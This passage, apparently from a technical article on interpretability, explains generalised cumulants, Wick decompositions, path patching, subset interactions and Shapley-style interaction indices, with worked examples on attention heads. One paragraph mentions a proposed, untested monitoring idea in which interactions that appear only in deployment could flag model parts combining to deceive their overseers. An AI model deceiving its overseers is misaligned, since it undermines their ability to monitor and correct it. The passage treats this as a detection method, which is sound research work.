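and similarly for the other two pairs. The second formula is the generalised covariance of $X$ and $Y$ after averaging over $Z$ separately. Only the term with all three variables in one block is still unknown, and subtracting the others gives it:

$$K_f(X,Y,Z) = E_{XYZ}[f] - E_{XY|Z}[f] - E_{XZ|Y}[f] - E_{YZ|X}[f] + 2E_{X|Y|Z}[f].$$

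The coefficients are those of the third-order Ursell function, and if $f$ is the product $xyz$ the formula reduces to it.

In an invented example, three heads each output 0 or 1. The first two are independent and equally likely to output either value, and the third outputs 1 when exactly one of the others does. The model outputs 1 if at least two heads output 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Where the activations come from | Average output | Coefficient |
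|---|---|---|
| All three from one prompt | 3/4 | 1 |
| $X$ and $Y$ from one prompt, $Z$ from another | 1/2 | −1 |
| $X$ and $Z$ from one prompt, $Y$ from another | 1/2 | −1 |
| $Y$ and $Z$ from one prompt, $X$ from another | 1/2 | −1 |
| Three separate prompts | 1/2 | 2 |

On real prompts the heads are either all off or exactly two are on, so the vote succeeds three times in four. Any two heads are independent, so keeping a pair together doesn't change the average output, and the three pair terms are zero. The three-way term is $3/4 - 3/2 + 1 = 1/4$. The average output of 3/4 is the sum of 1/2 from the heads' separate behaviour and 1/4 from all three occurring together.

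With four variables there is a new kind of term, which has two pairs:

$$K_f(X,Y|Z,W) = E_{XY|ZW}[f] - E_{X|Y|ZW}[f] - E_{XY|Z|W}[f] + E_{X|Y|Z|W}[f].$$

If $f$ is a product, this equals the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ times the covariance of $Z$ and $W$. In the earlier example of two coins, each recorded twice, this term is 1 and the four-way term is 0, as it should be for two independent tosses.

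### The top term and the Streitberg interaction

The term with all the variables in a single block, the top term, is the one that should isolate what the components do only together. It has a compact form that makes its behaviour much easier to predict. Assume for simplicity that the activations take finitely many values, and let $P_\pi$ be, as before, the table of probabilities that results from making the blocks of a partition $\pi$ independent. Drawing activations block by block means drawing from $P_\pi$, so

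$$E_\pi[f] = \sum_x f(x)\,P_\pi(x),$$

where $x$ runs over all combinations of activations.

MacLeod and colleagues prove that $E_\pi[f]$ is the sum of the terms $K_f$ for $\pi$ itself and for every partition that divides its blocks further. That gives one equation per partition. Möbius inversion solves these equations without using any property of $f$, so the solution has the coefficients of the Ursell function:

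$$K_f(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \sum_\pi (-1)^{k-1}(k-1)!\,E_\pi[f],$$

with $k$ the number of blocks in $\pi$. Writing out each average and collecting everything that multiplies $f(x)$ gives

$$K_f(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \sum_x f(x) \sum_\pi (-1)^{k-1}(k-1)!\,P_\pi(x) = \sum_x f(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

The inner sum is Streitberg's interaction table $\Delta$. MacLeod and colleagues do not mention Streitberg, but their top term, $K_f$, is a sum of the model's outputs weighted by the entries of that table, some of which are negative. $\Delta$ contains all the information about the prompts, and $f$ contains all the information about the model's response. If $f$ is 1 for a single combination of activations and 0 for all others, $K_f$ equals the entry of $\Delta$ for that combination. The top term is therefore zero for every possible $f$ only if every entry of $\Delta$ is zero.

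### Two ways for the top term to vanish

The formula has two consequences. One concerns the activations and the other the model's response to them.

*If the components split into independent groups, the top term is zero, however non-additive $f$ is.* Every entry of $\Delta$ is then zero, as Streitberg required when defining the table. Guella proves this directly from the coefficients. If a distribution already factorises along some partition $\sigma$, splitting it along another partition $\pi$ gives the same table as splitting it along both at once. Many choices of $\pi$ therefore give the same table, and their coefficients always add up to zero.

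*If $f$ is a sum of functions that each omit at least one component, the top term is zero, however strongly the activations depend on one another.* Suppose one of these functions omits the last component. Its value doesn't change when that component's activation does, so for each combination of the other activations we can first add up $\Delta$ over the last one. The claim is that this total is always zero. With three components, adding up over the third gives

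$$P_{12} - P_1P_2 - P_1P_2 - P_{12} + 2P_1P_2 = 0.$$

For any number of components, adding up over the last one simply deletes it from its block. Take a partition of the remaining components into $k$ blocks. It can arise from a partition in which the last component had a block to itself, with coefficient $(-1)^k k!$, or from $k$ partitions in which it belonged to one of the other blocks, each with coefficient $(-1)^{k-1}(k-1)!$. The total is

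$$(-1)^k k! + k\,(-1)^{k-1}(k-1)! = 0.$$

Guella also proves this for a wider family of interactions that includes Lancaster's. The argument holds whichever component a function omits, so every function in the sum contributes zero.

With two components, the second condition covers exactly the additive functions, but with three it also covers some non-additive ones. For example, each term of the output $xy + yz + xz$ omits one component, so its third-order term is zero and the interactions appear only in the pair terms. More generally, adding to $f$ any function that omits at least one component leaves the highest-order term unchanged.

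The top term can therefore be nonzero only when the model combines the parts non-additively and the parts are statistically dependent. This removes one weakness of the plain Ursell function, which can be nonzero even when the model only adds the parts' outputs. For example, three heads that copy a signal present on 10% of prompts have an Ursell function of 0.072 even if the model sums their outputs, but the generalised cumulant of that sum is zero. If the model instead outputs 1 only when all three heads are on, $f$ is the product of the activations and the generalised cumulant is again 0.072.

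The price is that a strong interaction can disappear.

### XOR, AND and a plain sum

An example with two fair bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, shows both the benefit and the drawback of the extension. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1, and AND outputs 1 when both are.

| Output $f$ | Average with separate draws | Average when the bits are identical | $K_f$, independent bits | $K_f$, identical bits |
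|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| AND | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

MacLeod and colleagues' averaged measure is zero for the sum in both cases, as it must be for an additive function. When the bits are independent, it is zero for all three functions, including XOR, which is about as non-additive as a function of two bits can be. They use XOR as their basic example of an interaction because the effect of changing one bit reverses when the other changes.

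For bits, dependence and interaction simply multiply. Every row and column of $\Delta$ sums to zero, so its four entries must be $c$, $-c$, $-c$ and $c$. The entry for both bits being 1 is $c = P(1,1) - P(1)P(1)$, with each factor being that bit's own probability of being 1, and this is the covariance. Hence

$$K_f(X,Y) = \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)\,\big[f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)\big].$$

The bracket is the interaction $I$ from the table of two heads near the start. It is −2 for XOR, 1 for AND and 0 for the sum. Identical fair bits have covariance 1/4, which gives the last column of the table above. If the bits are always opposite, the covariance is −1/4, so the nonzero values change sign to 1/2 for XOR and −1/4 for AND. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the sign of $K_f$ alone whether two components behave like an AND or an OR.

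For more than two bits, the same argument gives the product of the Ursell function and the alternating sum of $f$ over all settings of the bits. In the majority-vote example, these two factors are −1/8 and −2, and their product is the 1/4 found above.

With two bits, $K_f$ is zero only if one of its factors is zero. Real activations take many values, so positive and negative parts of the weighted sum can cancel. For example, let $X$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $Y = X^2$. The variables are dependent and $f = xy$ is non-additive, but both averages in $K_f$ are zero. For $f = x^2y$, the averages are 2/3 and 4/9, so $K_f = 2/9$. A zero is therefore weak evidence that the variables are independent or $f$ is additive, but a clearly nonzero value shows that the variables are dependent and $f$ is non-additive.

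### What varies, and over which prompts

The extension needs a source of randomness, and a single prompt does not provide one. A language model's logits are a fixed function of its prompt, and chance enters only afterwards, when a program picks a token from the probabilities. On one fixed prompt each head has one activation, so drawing the activations together or separately gives the same result, and every average $E_\pi[f]$ equals the output on that prompt. The term with all components in separate blocks therefore accounts for the whole output, and every term with two or more components in a block is zero. The heads can still interact strongly, in the sense that ablating two of them together has an effect that the single ablations do not predict.

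The value of a generalised cumulant therefore depends on the set of prompts as well as the model. If a head has the same activation on every prompt in the set, it is independent of everything else, so by the first condition every joint term that includes it is zero, even if the model could not do the task without it.

An experiment with ordinary patching shows how much this matters. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", with numbers from 0 to 100. The probability that the model continues with a number is normally 88.1%. They changed the input to two heads, one at a time. Adding random noise to the number lowered the probability to 82.5% for one head and 83.9% for the other, while substituting a prompt with a different number left it at 88.0% and 88.3%.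 They suggest that the two heads help the model recognise that the token is a number. Every prompt contains a number, so this information never varies, and a method that only exchanges activations between these prompts cannot detect it. They count this as an advantage because it lets researchers exclude such heads on purpose. They therefore treat the choice of prompts as part of the definition of the behaviour.

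### Attributing the output on a single prompt

Researchers often want to know why a model gave a particular answer, which averages over prompts do not explain. MacLeod and colleagues therefore define a second decomposition, which compares one prompt with a reference distribution of prompts. They call it the generalised Wick decomposition, after a construction for products named after the physicist Gian-Carlo Wick.

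Let $x$ and $y$ now be the two heads' actual activations on the prompt in question. The output splits into four parts:

$$f(x,y) = E_{XY}[f] + \big(E_Y[f(x,Y)] - E_{X|Y}[f]\big) + \big(E_X[f(X,y)] - E_{X|Y}[f]\big) + \omega_f(x,y).$$

The first part is the average output on the reference prompts. The second is the effect of the first head having the particular activation $x$, averaged over the other head's usual activations, and the third is the same for the second head. The remainder $\omega_f$ belongs to the combination:

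$$\omega_f(x,y) = f(x,y) - E_Y[f(x,Y)] - E_X[f(X,y)] + 2E_{X|Y}[f] - E_{XY}[f].$$

With more components, the output has one part for each subset of them, so ten components give 1,024 parts. MacLeod and colleagues define each part recursively as what remains of the output after subtracting the parts for smaller subsets.

For XOR with independent fair bits, all the reference averages are 1/2. On a prompt where the bits are 1 and 0, the output of 1 splits into 1/2 for the average, 0 for each bit alone, and 1/2 for their interaction. On a prompt where both bits are 0, the interaction is −1/2 and the output is 0. The two outputs differ only because of the interaction, whose positive and negative values cancel on average. MacLeod and colleagues prove that $\omega_f$ averages to zero over the reference distribution for any $f$ and any number of components.

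The formula also shows how the two decompositions fit together:

$$\omega_f(x,y) = \big(f(x,y) - E_Y[f(x,Y)] - E_X[f(X,y)] + E_{X|Y}[f]\big) - K_f(X,Y).$$

The large bracket is the interaction $I$ on this prompt when a researcher ablates each head by resampling its activation from a separate reference prompt. The bracket's average over prompts is $K_f(X,Y)$, and the Wick term is this prompt's deviation from that average. For the product function, the Wick term is $(x - E[X])(y - E[Y]) - \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$. MacLeod and colleagues describe it as measuring how much the two values are "more together" than expected from their covariance.

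Components can interact on a prompt even when their Wick term is zero. For example, a model that computes the AND of two bits outputs 1 when both bits are 1. Suppose each bit is 1 on half of the reference prompts. If the bits are independent in the reference set, the output splits into 1/4 for the average, 1/4 for each bit and 1/4 for the combination. If they are always identical there, the split is 1/2 for the average, 1/4 for each bit and 0 for the combination. The model computes AND in both cases, but in the second the average already includes the interaction because the bits always occur together.

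This makes the decomposition better suited to noticing unusual interactions than to listing all of them, which is close to what its inventors wanted it for. They suggest computing attributions on prompts where people have supervised the model thoroughly, and again in deployment. An interaction that is large only in deployment would indicate that the model is working in a qualitatively new way, for example that some of its parts are combining to deceive its overseers. The inventors present this as a possible future direction and did not test it.

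### Paths through an unrolled network

So far $f$ has taken each component's activation as a separate input. This is awkward in a real model because later heads read the outputs of earlier heads, so changing one activation changes others. MacLeod and colleagues intend their decompositions for a version of the network in which every input is separate. This version comes from path patching, which Wang and colleagues used in a simple form on the IOI task and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised.

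Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the residual stream. On input $x$ it computes

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input appears four times, once for each path through the network: through both layers, through either one alone, or through neither. Giving every appearance its own name unrolls the network into a tree:

$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

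The tree gives the same output as the network when all four places hold the same prompt. Replacing only $x_3$ with a different prompt shows what happens when $f_1$ receives wrong information from $f_0$ while everything else stays intact.

The tree is a function of four inputs, so it can serve as $f$. Suppose a linear map turns its output into a logit. There are 15 generalised cumulants, but $x_0$ and $x_1$ each appear in a term of their own, so by the second vanishing condition any block that contains one of them together with another input gives zero. Only two cumulants can be nonzero: the one with all four inputs separate, and the one that keeps $x_2$ and $x_3$ together, since only these two are combined inside $f_1$. MacLeod and colleagues hope that explanations will generally have this form, with most terms zero or negligible.

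All the inputs of a tree are copies of the same prompt, so they are completely dependent. The first vanishing condition can still hold in effect. If one path uses only the first word of a prompt, another uses only the last, and the two words are independent across the prompt set, then the paths' generalised covariance is zero even if the model combines them by XOR.

Path patching tests whether a chosen set of paths accounts for a behaviour. The researcher feeds the original prompt to those paths and a different prompt to all the others, then measures how much the output changes. In the notation above, this compares the average output when all paths receive the same prompt with the average when the important paths receive one prompt and the unimportant ones another. MacLeod and colleagues show that the second average is the sum of all the generalised cumulants in which no block contains paths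 from both groups. The difference between the two averages is therefore the sum of the remaining cumulants. With two important and two unimportant paths, 11 of the 15 cumulants remain, and a successful test establishes only that their sum is small.

The identity applies to average outputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues mostly use a stricter measure, the average size of the change on each prompt, because in an average output gains on some prompts can cancel losses on others. Generalised cumulants explain that measure only if the researcher builds the comparison with the original output into $f$.

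The two methods also conflict somewhat over how many prompts to mix. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend feeding the same replacement prompt to all the unimportant paths. In their example, a network averages three copies of the same function. If all three copies receive the same replacement prompt, the average equals the function's value on a real prompt. Three different replacement prompts produce a blend that would generally not occur on any prompt, and later layers may react to it strangely. But every partition with three or more blocks requires such mixtures, and their coefficients in the top term are large.

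For single prompts, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues keep the original prompt fixed, average over many replacement prompts, and record how the loss on the actual next token changes. The loss is lower when the model gives that token more probability. They trained a small two-layer model and ran it on a news article that mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", the model predicts "Folk" because that word followed "Newport" earlier. Feeding other prompts to some of the paths through one head weakened this prediction and lowered the loss on "Jazz". The result is a single number for the whole set of paths. MacLeod and colleagues propose using the generalised Wick decomposition to divide such a number among individual paths and combinations of them.

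### What it costs, and what people have measured

The highest-order term needs one average per partition of the components: 2 for two components, 5 for three, 15 for four and 115,975 for ten. Each average takes many runs of the model, so at 1,000 runs per average, ten components would need about 116 million runs. MacLeod and colleagues say that the second-order term is easy to compute, but that their sample code is probably slow for high orders.

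The large coefficients are a worse problem than the number of runs. With ten components, the average over ten separate prompts has coefficient $-9!$, or −362,880, so an error of 0.001 in that average would shift the result by about 363 unless errors in the other averages offset it. When the variables are multiplied together, subtracting their means first removes most of the large coefficients. Subtracting functions that omit a component helps here in a similar way and does not change the top term, but a researcher would first have to estimate those functions.

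Unrolling a model doubles the number of paths with each layer, so GPT-2 small, with 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, has $2^{24}$ or about 16.8 million paths, even without separating individual heads or token positions. Any practical analysis has to put these paths into a few groups and treat each group as one variable.

No published study appears to have computed generalised cumulants or generalised Wick terms in a language model at scale. The paper that introduced them consists of definitions, proofs and code. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran path patching on models up to GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards at 1.5 billion parameters. They tested sets of paths but did not separate the interactions within a set.

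The ablation of name movers on the IOI task, described earlier, may come closest to a measurement. MacLeod and colleagues regard it as roughly a generalised covariance between the name movers and their backups, since it compares the backups' effect with the name movers intact and with them ablated. The match is only rough because the experiment resampled one group and knocked out the other. The expression they give is actually minus the generalised covariance.

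Newer work has measured related quantities more directly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating all eleven name movers and backups in GPT-2 small together lowers the right name's margin over the wrong one by 1.30, from 2.57, while the eleven single effects add up to only 0.67. A random set of eleven heads was approximately additive, so the mismatch does not come from ablating many heads at once alone. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports measurements on pairs of early MLP layers in the same model, on a task where the model must complete a span of years with a year later than the first. Ablating one layer lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating another lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum. These experiments establish that substantial interactions exist. They don't compare activations drawn together with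 activations drawn separately, so they don't show how much of the model's average output depends on components varying together.

*Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion* (2025) applies a different kind of cumulant to language models, derived from a series for the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how spread out its prediction is. In later layers, the higher-order cumulants grew and varied considerably on structured prompts, but much less on shuffled ones. These cumulants describe the prediction at each layer as a whole and do not assign any part of it to a particular set of heads.

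## Interactions computed by ablating sets of components

On a single prompt nothing varies, so every generalised cumulant that joins two components is zero. A researcher can still study interactions by leaving a chosen set $S$ of components intact, ablating the rest and recording the output $v(S)$, for example the logit difference. With $n$ components there are $2^n$ such outputs, from $v(\varnothing)$ with everything ablated to the output with everything intact.

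### Inclusion and exclusion

The subset interaction of a set is what remains of its output after subtracting the contributions of all the smaller sets inside it. A single head contributes $I(A) = v(A) - v(\varnothing)$. For two heads, what remains is

$$I(AB) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing),$$

which is the $I$ of the earlier two-head table. Continuing in this way gives, for any set,

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

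where $|S|$ is the number of components in $S$. This alternating addition and subtraction is known as inclusion and exclusion. Other fields use the same formula under other names. Jansma (2024), in *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems*, lists epistasis in genetics, where $v$ might be a person's height given a set of genetic variants, and synergy in game theory, where $v$ is what a group of players can earn together.

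Adding the terms up again recovers every output:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T).$$

The terms $I(T)$ for all subsets $T$ of $S$ add up to $v(S)$ because the outputs of smaller subsets cancel. For any smaller subset $R$, some component is in $S$ but not in $R$. The sets $T$ that contain $R$ can be paired so that the two sets in each pair differ only in this component, and their terms include $v(R)$ with opposite signs. If $S$ contains all the components, the terms for non-empty sets therefore add up to the joint effect, $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$.

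Suppose heads A and B do the same job, so that either one alone is enough, and head C triples the effect of whichever is working. The outputs below are invented.

| Intact heads | Output $v$ | Subset interaction $I$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | −1 |
| A and C | 3 | 2 |
| B and C | 3 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 3 | −2 |

The last entry is $3 - 1 - 3 - 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 - 0 = -2$, and the column adds up to 3, the output of the intact model. The −1 for A and B cancels the double counting of two heads that do the same job. The −2 cancels the double counting of C's boost, which appears once with A and once with B but raises the intact model's output only once.

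Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, call these terms Harsanyi interactions, after the economist John Harsanyi, and interpret each one as an AND, meaning that $I(S)$ is added to the output only if every member of $S$ is present. This interpretation is always possible because $2^n$ terms can reproduce any $2^n$ outputs, so it is not evidence that the model computes ANDs. For example, heads A and B form an OR, but the formula represents it as a term for each head and a negative term for the pair.

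Whether a few terms are enough has to be tested by experiment. Ren and colleagues masked parts of the input to three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, not internal components, and found that terms for large sets were usually close to zero. They also proved that few terms matter if large sets have no interactions, the output rises on average as more of the input is present, and the output does not drop sharply when parts are missing. Attention heads may not meet the second condition, because some, such as the negative name movers on the IOI task, lower the correct answer's logit.

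### When a subset interaction is zero

Suppose the output is a sum $v = g + h$, where some components of $S$ affect only $g$ and the others affect only $h$. Then $I(S) = 0$.

To prove this, we pick a component of $S$ that does not affect $g$, and pair each subset of $S$ that lacks this component with the same subset plus the component. $g$ has the same value on both subsets in a pair, and these values enter the formula with opposite signs because the subsets' sizes differ by one, so they cancel. Therefore $g$ contributes nothing to $I(S)$. The same argument, using a component that does not affect $h$, shows that $h$ contributes nothing either.

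The proof works as long as each part leaves out at least one component of $S$, as with the generalised cumulant, so $xy + yz + xz$ again has no three-way term. The converse also holds, because if $I(S) = 0$, the formula for adding the terms back up gives the output as a sum over smaller sets, each of which lacks some component of $S$. A zero is therefore more informative here than for the Ursell function, which can be zero even when the variables do not split. But this conclusion holds only when everything outside $S$ is ablated. To show that two groups of components contribute separately, a researcher has to check that every term with members in both groups is zero.

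| | Ursell function | Subset interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over | Partitions of the variables | Subsets of the components |
| Coefficients | $(-1)^{k-1}(k-1)!$ for $k$ blocks | 1 or −1 |
| Zero if | The variables split into two independent groups | The output is a sum of two parts that share no component of the set |
| A nonzero value shows | Statistical dependence | Non-additivity |
| Data needed | Activations on many prompts | Ablations, on one prompt or more |
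| Terms in the formula, 4 components | 15 | 16 |
| Terms in the formula, 10 components | 115,975 | 1,024 |

(The 115,975 terms of the Ursell function are products of only 1,023 different averages, one for each non-empty subset of the variables. The generalised cumulant needs a separate average for every term.)

Jansma derives both columns by applying the Möbius inversion theorem to two ways of dividing a whole into parts. Dividing a set of variables into blocks gives the Ursell function, and listing its subsets gives subset interactions. The imperfect gas contains an example of each, because the three-way term of the logarithm of the weight is a subset interaction in which $v$ is the logarithm of a group's weight.

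The smaller coefficients also make subset interactions less sensitive to noise. If each of the 1,024 outputs for ten components has an independent error of 0.01, the ten-way term has an error of about 0.32. An error of 0.01 in a single average can shift the ten-way generalised cumulant by thousands.

Lancaster's interaction, which is simpler than Streitberg's and differs from it when there are four or more variables, belongs partly in both columns. Guella writes it as an alternating sum over subsets, in which the variables in the subset keep their joint distribution and all the others become independent. This corresponds to an ablation experiment in which each intact component keeps its activation on the prompt and each ablated component gets an activation from its own randomly drawn prompt. The highest-order subset interaction, averaged over many prompts, is then the sum of the model's outputs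 weighted by Lancaster's table. This average equals the generalised cumulant for two or three components, but may not for four.

If the model multiplies all four records of the two coins that were each recorded twice, the output is 1 with all four intact and 0 otherwise, because an ablated record averages zero. The four-way subset interaction is therefore 1 on every prompt, while the four-way cumulant is 0. Both values are correct, because the model combines all four inputs non-additively and the inputs come from two unrelated tosses.

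### What "ablated" means, and what else is intact

Subset interactions depend on the value that replaces an ablated component. If the output is the product of two activations $x$ and $y$, and ablation sets them to $x_0$ and $y_0$, then

$$I(XY) = (x - x_0)(y - y_0), \qquad I(X) = (x - x_0)\,y_0.$$

The interaction assigned to a pair of heads depends on the ablation method, even when the model is the same. When both heads have an activation of 1, zero ablation assigns the whole output of 1 to the pair. Mean ablation, with average activations of 1/2, assigns 1/4 to the pair and 1/4 to each head, and the remaining 1/4 is the output with both heads ablated.

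They also depend on the state of the remaining components. $I(AB)$ describes heads A and B with every other component ablated, whereas most ablation studies start from the intact model. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, write $\Delta_S v(C)$ for the interaction of $S$ when a further set of components, the context $C$, is intact. For two heads,

$$\Delta_{AB}v(C) = v(C \cup AB) - v(C \cup A) - v(C \cup B) + v(C).$$

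When $C$ is intact, the interaction between A and B equals the sum of the subset interactions of $AB$ with each subset of $C$, including the empty one. In the three-head example, A and B have an interaction of −1 when C is ablated and $-1 - 2 = -3$ when C is intact. A researcher who ablated A and B in the working model would find the −3, because ablating either head alone doesn't change the output and ablating both removes all of it.

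Ablating a component can also change what later components compute, and $v$ includes that change. A backup head that becomes active when another head is ablated therefore produces an interaction, even if the two heads never affect the output at the same time.

### Fourier coefficients and interaction indices

When the number of components $n$ is large, $2^n$ terms are too many to read, so researchers often report only the terms for single components and pairs. They then have to decide how to handle the terms for larger sets. Several standard measures redistribute the same subset interactions in different ways.

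For single components the usual answer is the Shapley value, which splits each term equally among its members:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}.$$

In the three-head example, A and B each receive $1 - \frac12 + 1 - \frac23 = 0.83$, and C receives $1.33$. The shares add up to 3. The Shapley value is the only score that meets four conditions: it is linear in $v$, it gives interchangeable components equal scores, it gives zero to a component that never changes the output, and its scores add up to the joint effect. Tsai and colleagues point out that the corresponding conditions for pairs and larger sets do not determine a unique index, so each interaction index adds a condition or drops one.

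The *Shapley interaction index* averages $\Delta_S v(C)$ over contexts $C$. Each context is the set of components added before $S$ when components are added in a random order, with the members of $S$ added as a single unit. The scores need not add up to the joint effect.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) restored that requirement. The researcher chooses an explanation order, which is the size of the largest sets to be scored. Each smaller set's score is its own subset interaction. Each set $S$ of the largest size is scored by averaging $\Delta_S v(C)$ over random orderings of the components, where $C$ contains the components that come before every member of $S$. Together, the scores of these largest sets therefore also include the interactions of all sets too large to be scored.

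In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai and colleagues choose scores for sets of components, up to the explanation order, so that the scores of the subsets of $S$ add up as closely as possible to $v(S)$ for every $S$. They weight the errors according to the size of $S$ and require an exact match when all components are intact and when all are ablated.

The *Fourier coefficients* keep all $2^n$ terms but use a different building block. Where a subset interaction switches on only when all members of a set are intact, a Fourier term changes sign whenever one member is ablated:

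$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S) = (-1)^{|T|} \sum_{R \supseteq T} \frac{I(R)}{2^{|R|}}.$$

If an output equals $c$ when three heads are all intact and 0 otherwise, its only subset interaction is a three-way term of size $c$.

| Measure | Each head | Each pair | All three | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset interactions | 0 | 0 | $c$ | Every output |
| Fourier coefficients | $-c/8$ | $c/8$ | $-c/8$ | Every output, and the average squared output |
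| Shapley interaction index | $c/3$ | $c/2$ | $c$ | The Shapley value of each head |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 0 | $c/3$ | Not scored | The joint effect, and terms below order 2 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | $-c/6$ | $c/2$ | Not scored | The joint effect, with the best overall fit |

The Fourier coefficients also include a constant of $c/8$. The pair scores follow from the random orders, because two heads interact only if the third is already intact. The third head comes before both of them in a third of all orders, or in half of all orders if the pair is glued together and placed as a single unit.

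The Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores both predict the full output of $c$ exactly, but their errors differ when some heads are ablated. With two heads intact, the true output is 0, while Shapley-Taylor predicts $c/3$ and Faith-Shap predicts $-c/6 - c/6 + c/2 = c/6$. With one head intact, Shapley-Taylor is exact and Faith-Shap is off by $c/6$. Over all six partly ablated settings, Faith-Shap's total squared error is $c^2/6$, half that of Shapley-Taylor.

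Each index gives misleading scores in some cases. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a majority vote, whose output is 1 if at least two of three components are intact. The subset interaction of each pair is 1 and that of all three is −2, so the Shapley interaction index of each pair is $1 - 2/2 = 0$, even though the output depends only on how many components are intact together. The Shapley-Taylor score is 1/3 for each pair. Tsai and colleagues reply with an example in which 11 people work on a task. A person working alone achieves nothing. In a group of two or more, each person adds 1 and friction between each pair subtracts 0.2, so all 11 together achieve $11 - 0.2 \times 55 = 0$. Every Shapley-Taylor score up to order 2 is zero. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to construct the example.

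Fourier coefficients have the advantage that their squares add up to the average squared output over all $2^n$ settings. Leaving out some coefficients therefore produces a mean squared error equal to the sum of the omitted coefficients' squares, and an approximation that predicts the outputs well must also have accurate coefficients. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) relies on this property and gives formulas for converting Fourier coefficients into the other indices. The drawback is that a single AND of three heads takes eight coefficients to represent.

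### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that a single signed score for a pair, whichever index produces it, mixes up what a component contributes alone, what others could supply in its place, and what it contributes only in combination. They propose three numbers per component instead.

Let $L(C)$ be the model's loss when only the components in $C$ are intact. The gain from component $i$ in context $C$ is $L(C) - L(C \cup i)$. Three of these gains matter: the smallest over all contexts, the largest over all contexts, and the gain $\pi_i$ when nothing else is intact. The parts are then

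$$U_i = \text{smallest gain}, \qquad R_i = \pi_i - U_i, \qquad S_i = \text{largest gain} - \pi_i,$$

which they call unique, redundant and synergistic. Together they add up to the largest gain.

In the three-head example, we count a rise in output as a fall in loss. Restoring A then gains 1 when neither B nor C is intact, 0 when only B is intact, 3 when only C is intact, and 0 when both are intact. A's unique part is 0, its redundant part is 1 and its synergistic part is 2. For C, the same parts are 0, 0 and 2. These parts describe the two heads better than their Shapley values of 0.83 and 1.33, because they show that A is replaceable and that C is useless alone.

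#### The XOR theorem

The central theorem uses three fair bits and a model that outputs their XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A missing bit takes a random value, and the output is averaged over those values. If any bit is missing, this average is 1/2. All pair interactions are therefore zero, and the three-way term is the true output minus 1/2, which is either 1/2 or −1/2.

According to the theorem, one family of indices, including Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, assigns zero to every pair. Another family, including the Shapley interaction index, assigns every pair 1/4 or −1/4. The three-part description of each bit is $(0, 0, \frac12)$, which means its effect is purely synergistic.

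The pair scores are zero only at explanation order 3 or above. At order 2, the formula of Dhamdhere and colleagues for Shapley-Taylor gives each pair $c/3$, and that of Tsai and colleagues for Faith-Shap gives $c/2$. For $c = \pm\frac12$, these are ±1/6 and ±1/4. At order 3 or above, both indices also score the triple and assign it the whole ±1/2, so a researcher would miss the interaction only by ignoring that score.

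The result also depends on replacing missing bits at random, as the theorem specifies. Suppose all three bits are 1 and ablation sets a missing bit to 0. The output is 1 when an odd number of bits are intact, which gives subset interactions of 1 for each bit, −2 for each pair and 4 for all three. The Shapley interaction index of each pair is $-2 + 4/2 = 0$. Each pair therefore has a nonzero subset interaction and a zero Shapley interaction index, the reverse of the result with random replacement.

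Part of the contrast arises because Aghilar and colleagues apply the indices to the model's output but compute their own three parts from its loss. If they applied the indices to the reduction in loss instead, the three-way term would be +1/2 on every input and the Shapley interaction index would be +1/4 for every pair, so the signs would no longer change.

In an experiment with networks trained on this XOR, the parts reportedly recover up to 411 times as much signal as pair scores. That ratio is hard to reconcile with pair scores of ±1/4, since the parts cannot exceed a few units. Signed scores would cancel if averaged over inputs, which may explain the ratio. A test with a known mixture of mechanisms is more informative. The estimated unique parts correlated with the true ones at 0.98 and the synergy of pairs at 0.91, but redundancy correlated at only 0.19 for single features and 0.26 for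 pairs.

#### Does a single number lose the distinction?

Aghilar and colleagues limit the theorem to XOR and similar cases, where all the interaction is of order three or above, and say that it is not a universal impossibility result. The general point is sound within those limits, and the majority vote shows it more clearly than XOR does. Two voters interact like an AND ($\Delta = 1$) when the third is ablated and like an OR ($\Delta = -1$) when it is intact. The Shapley interaction index averages these values to zero, which is also the score of two components that never interact. Reporting the extremes, +1 and −1, would distinguish the two cases.

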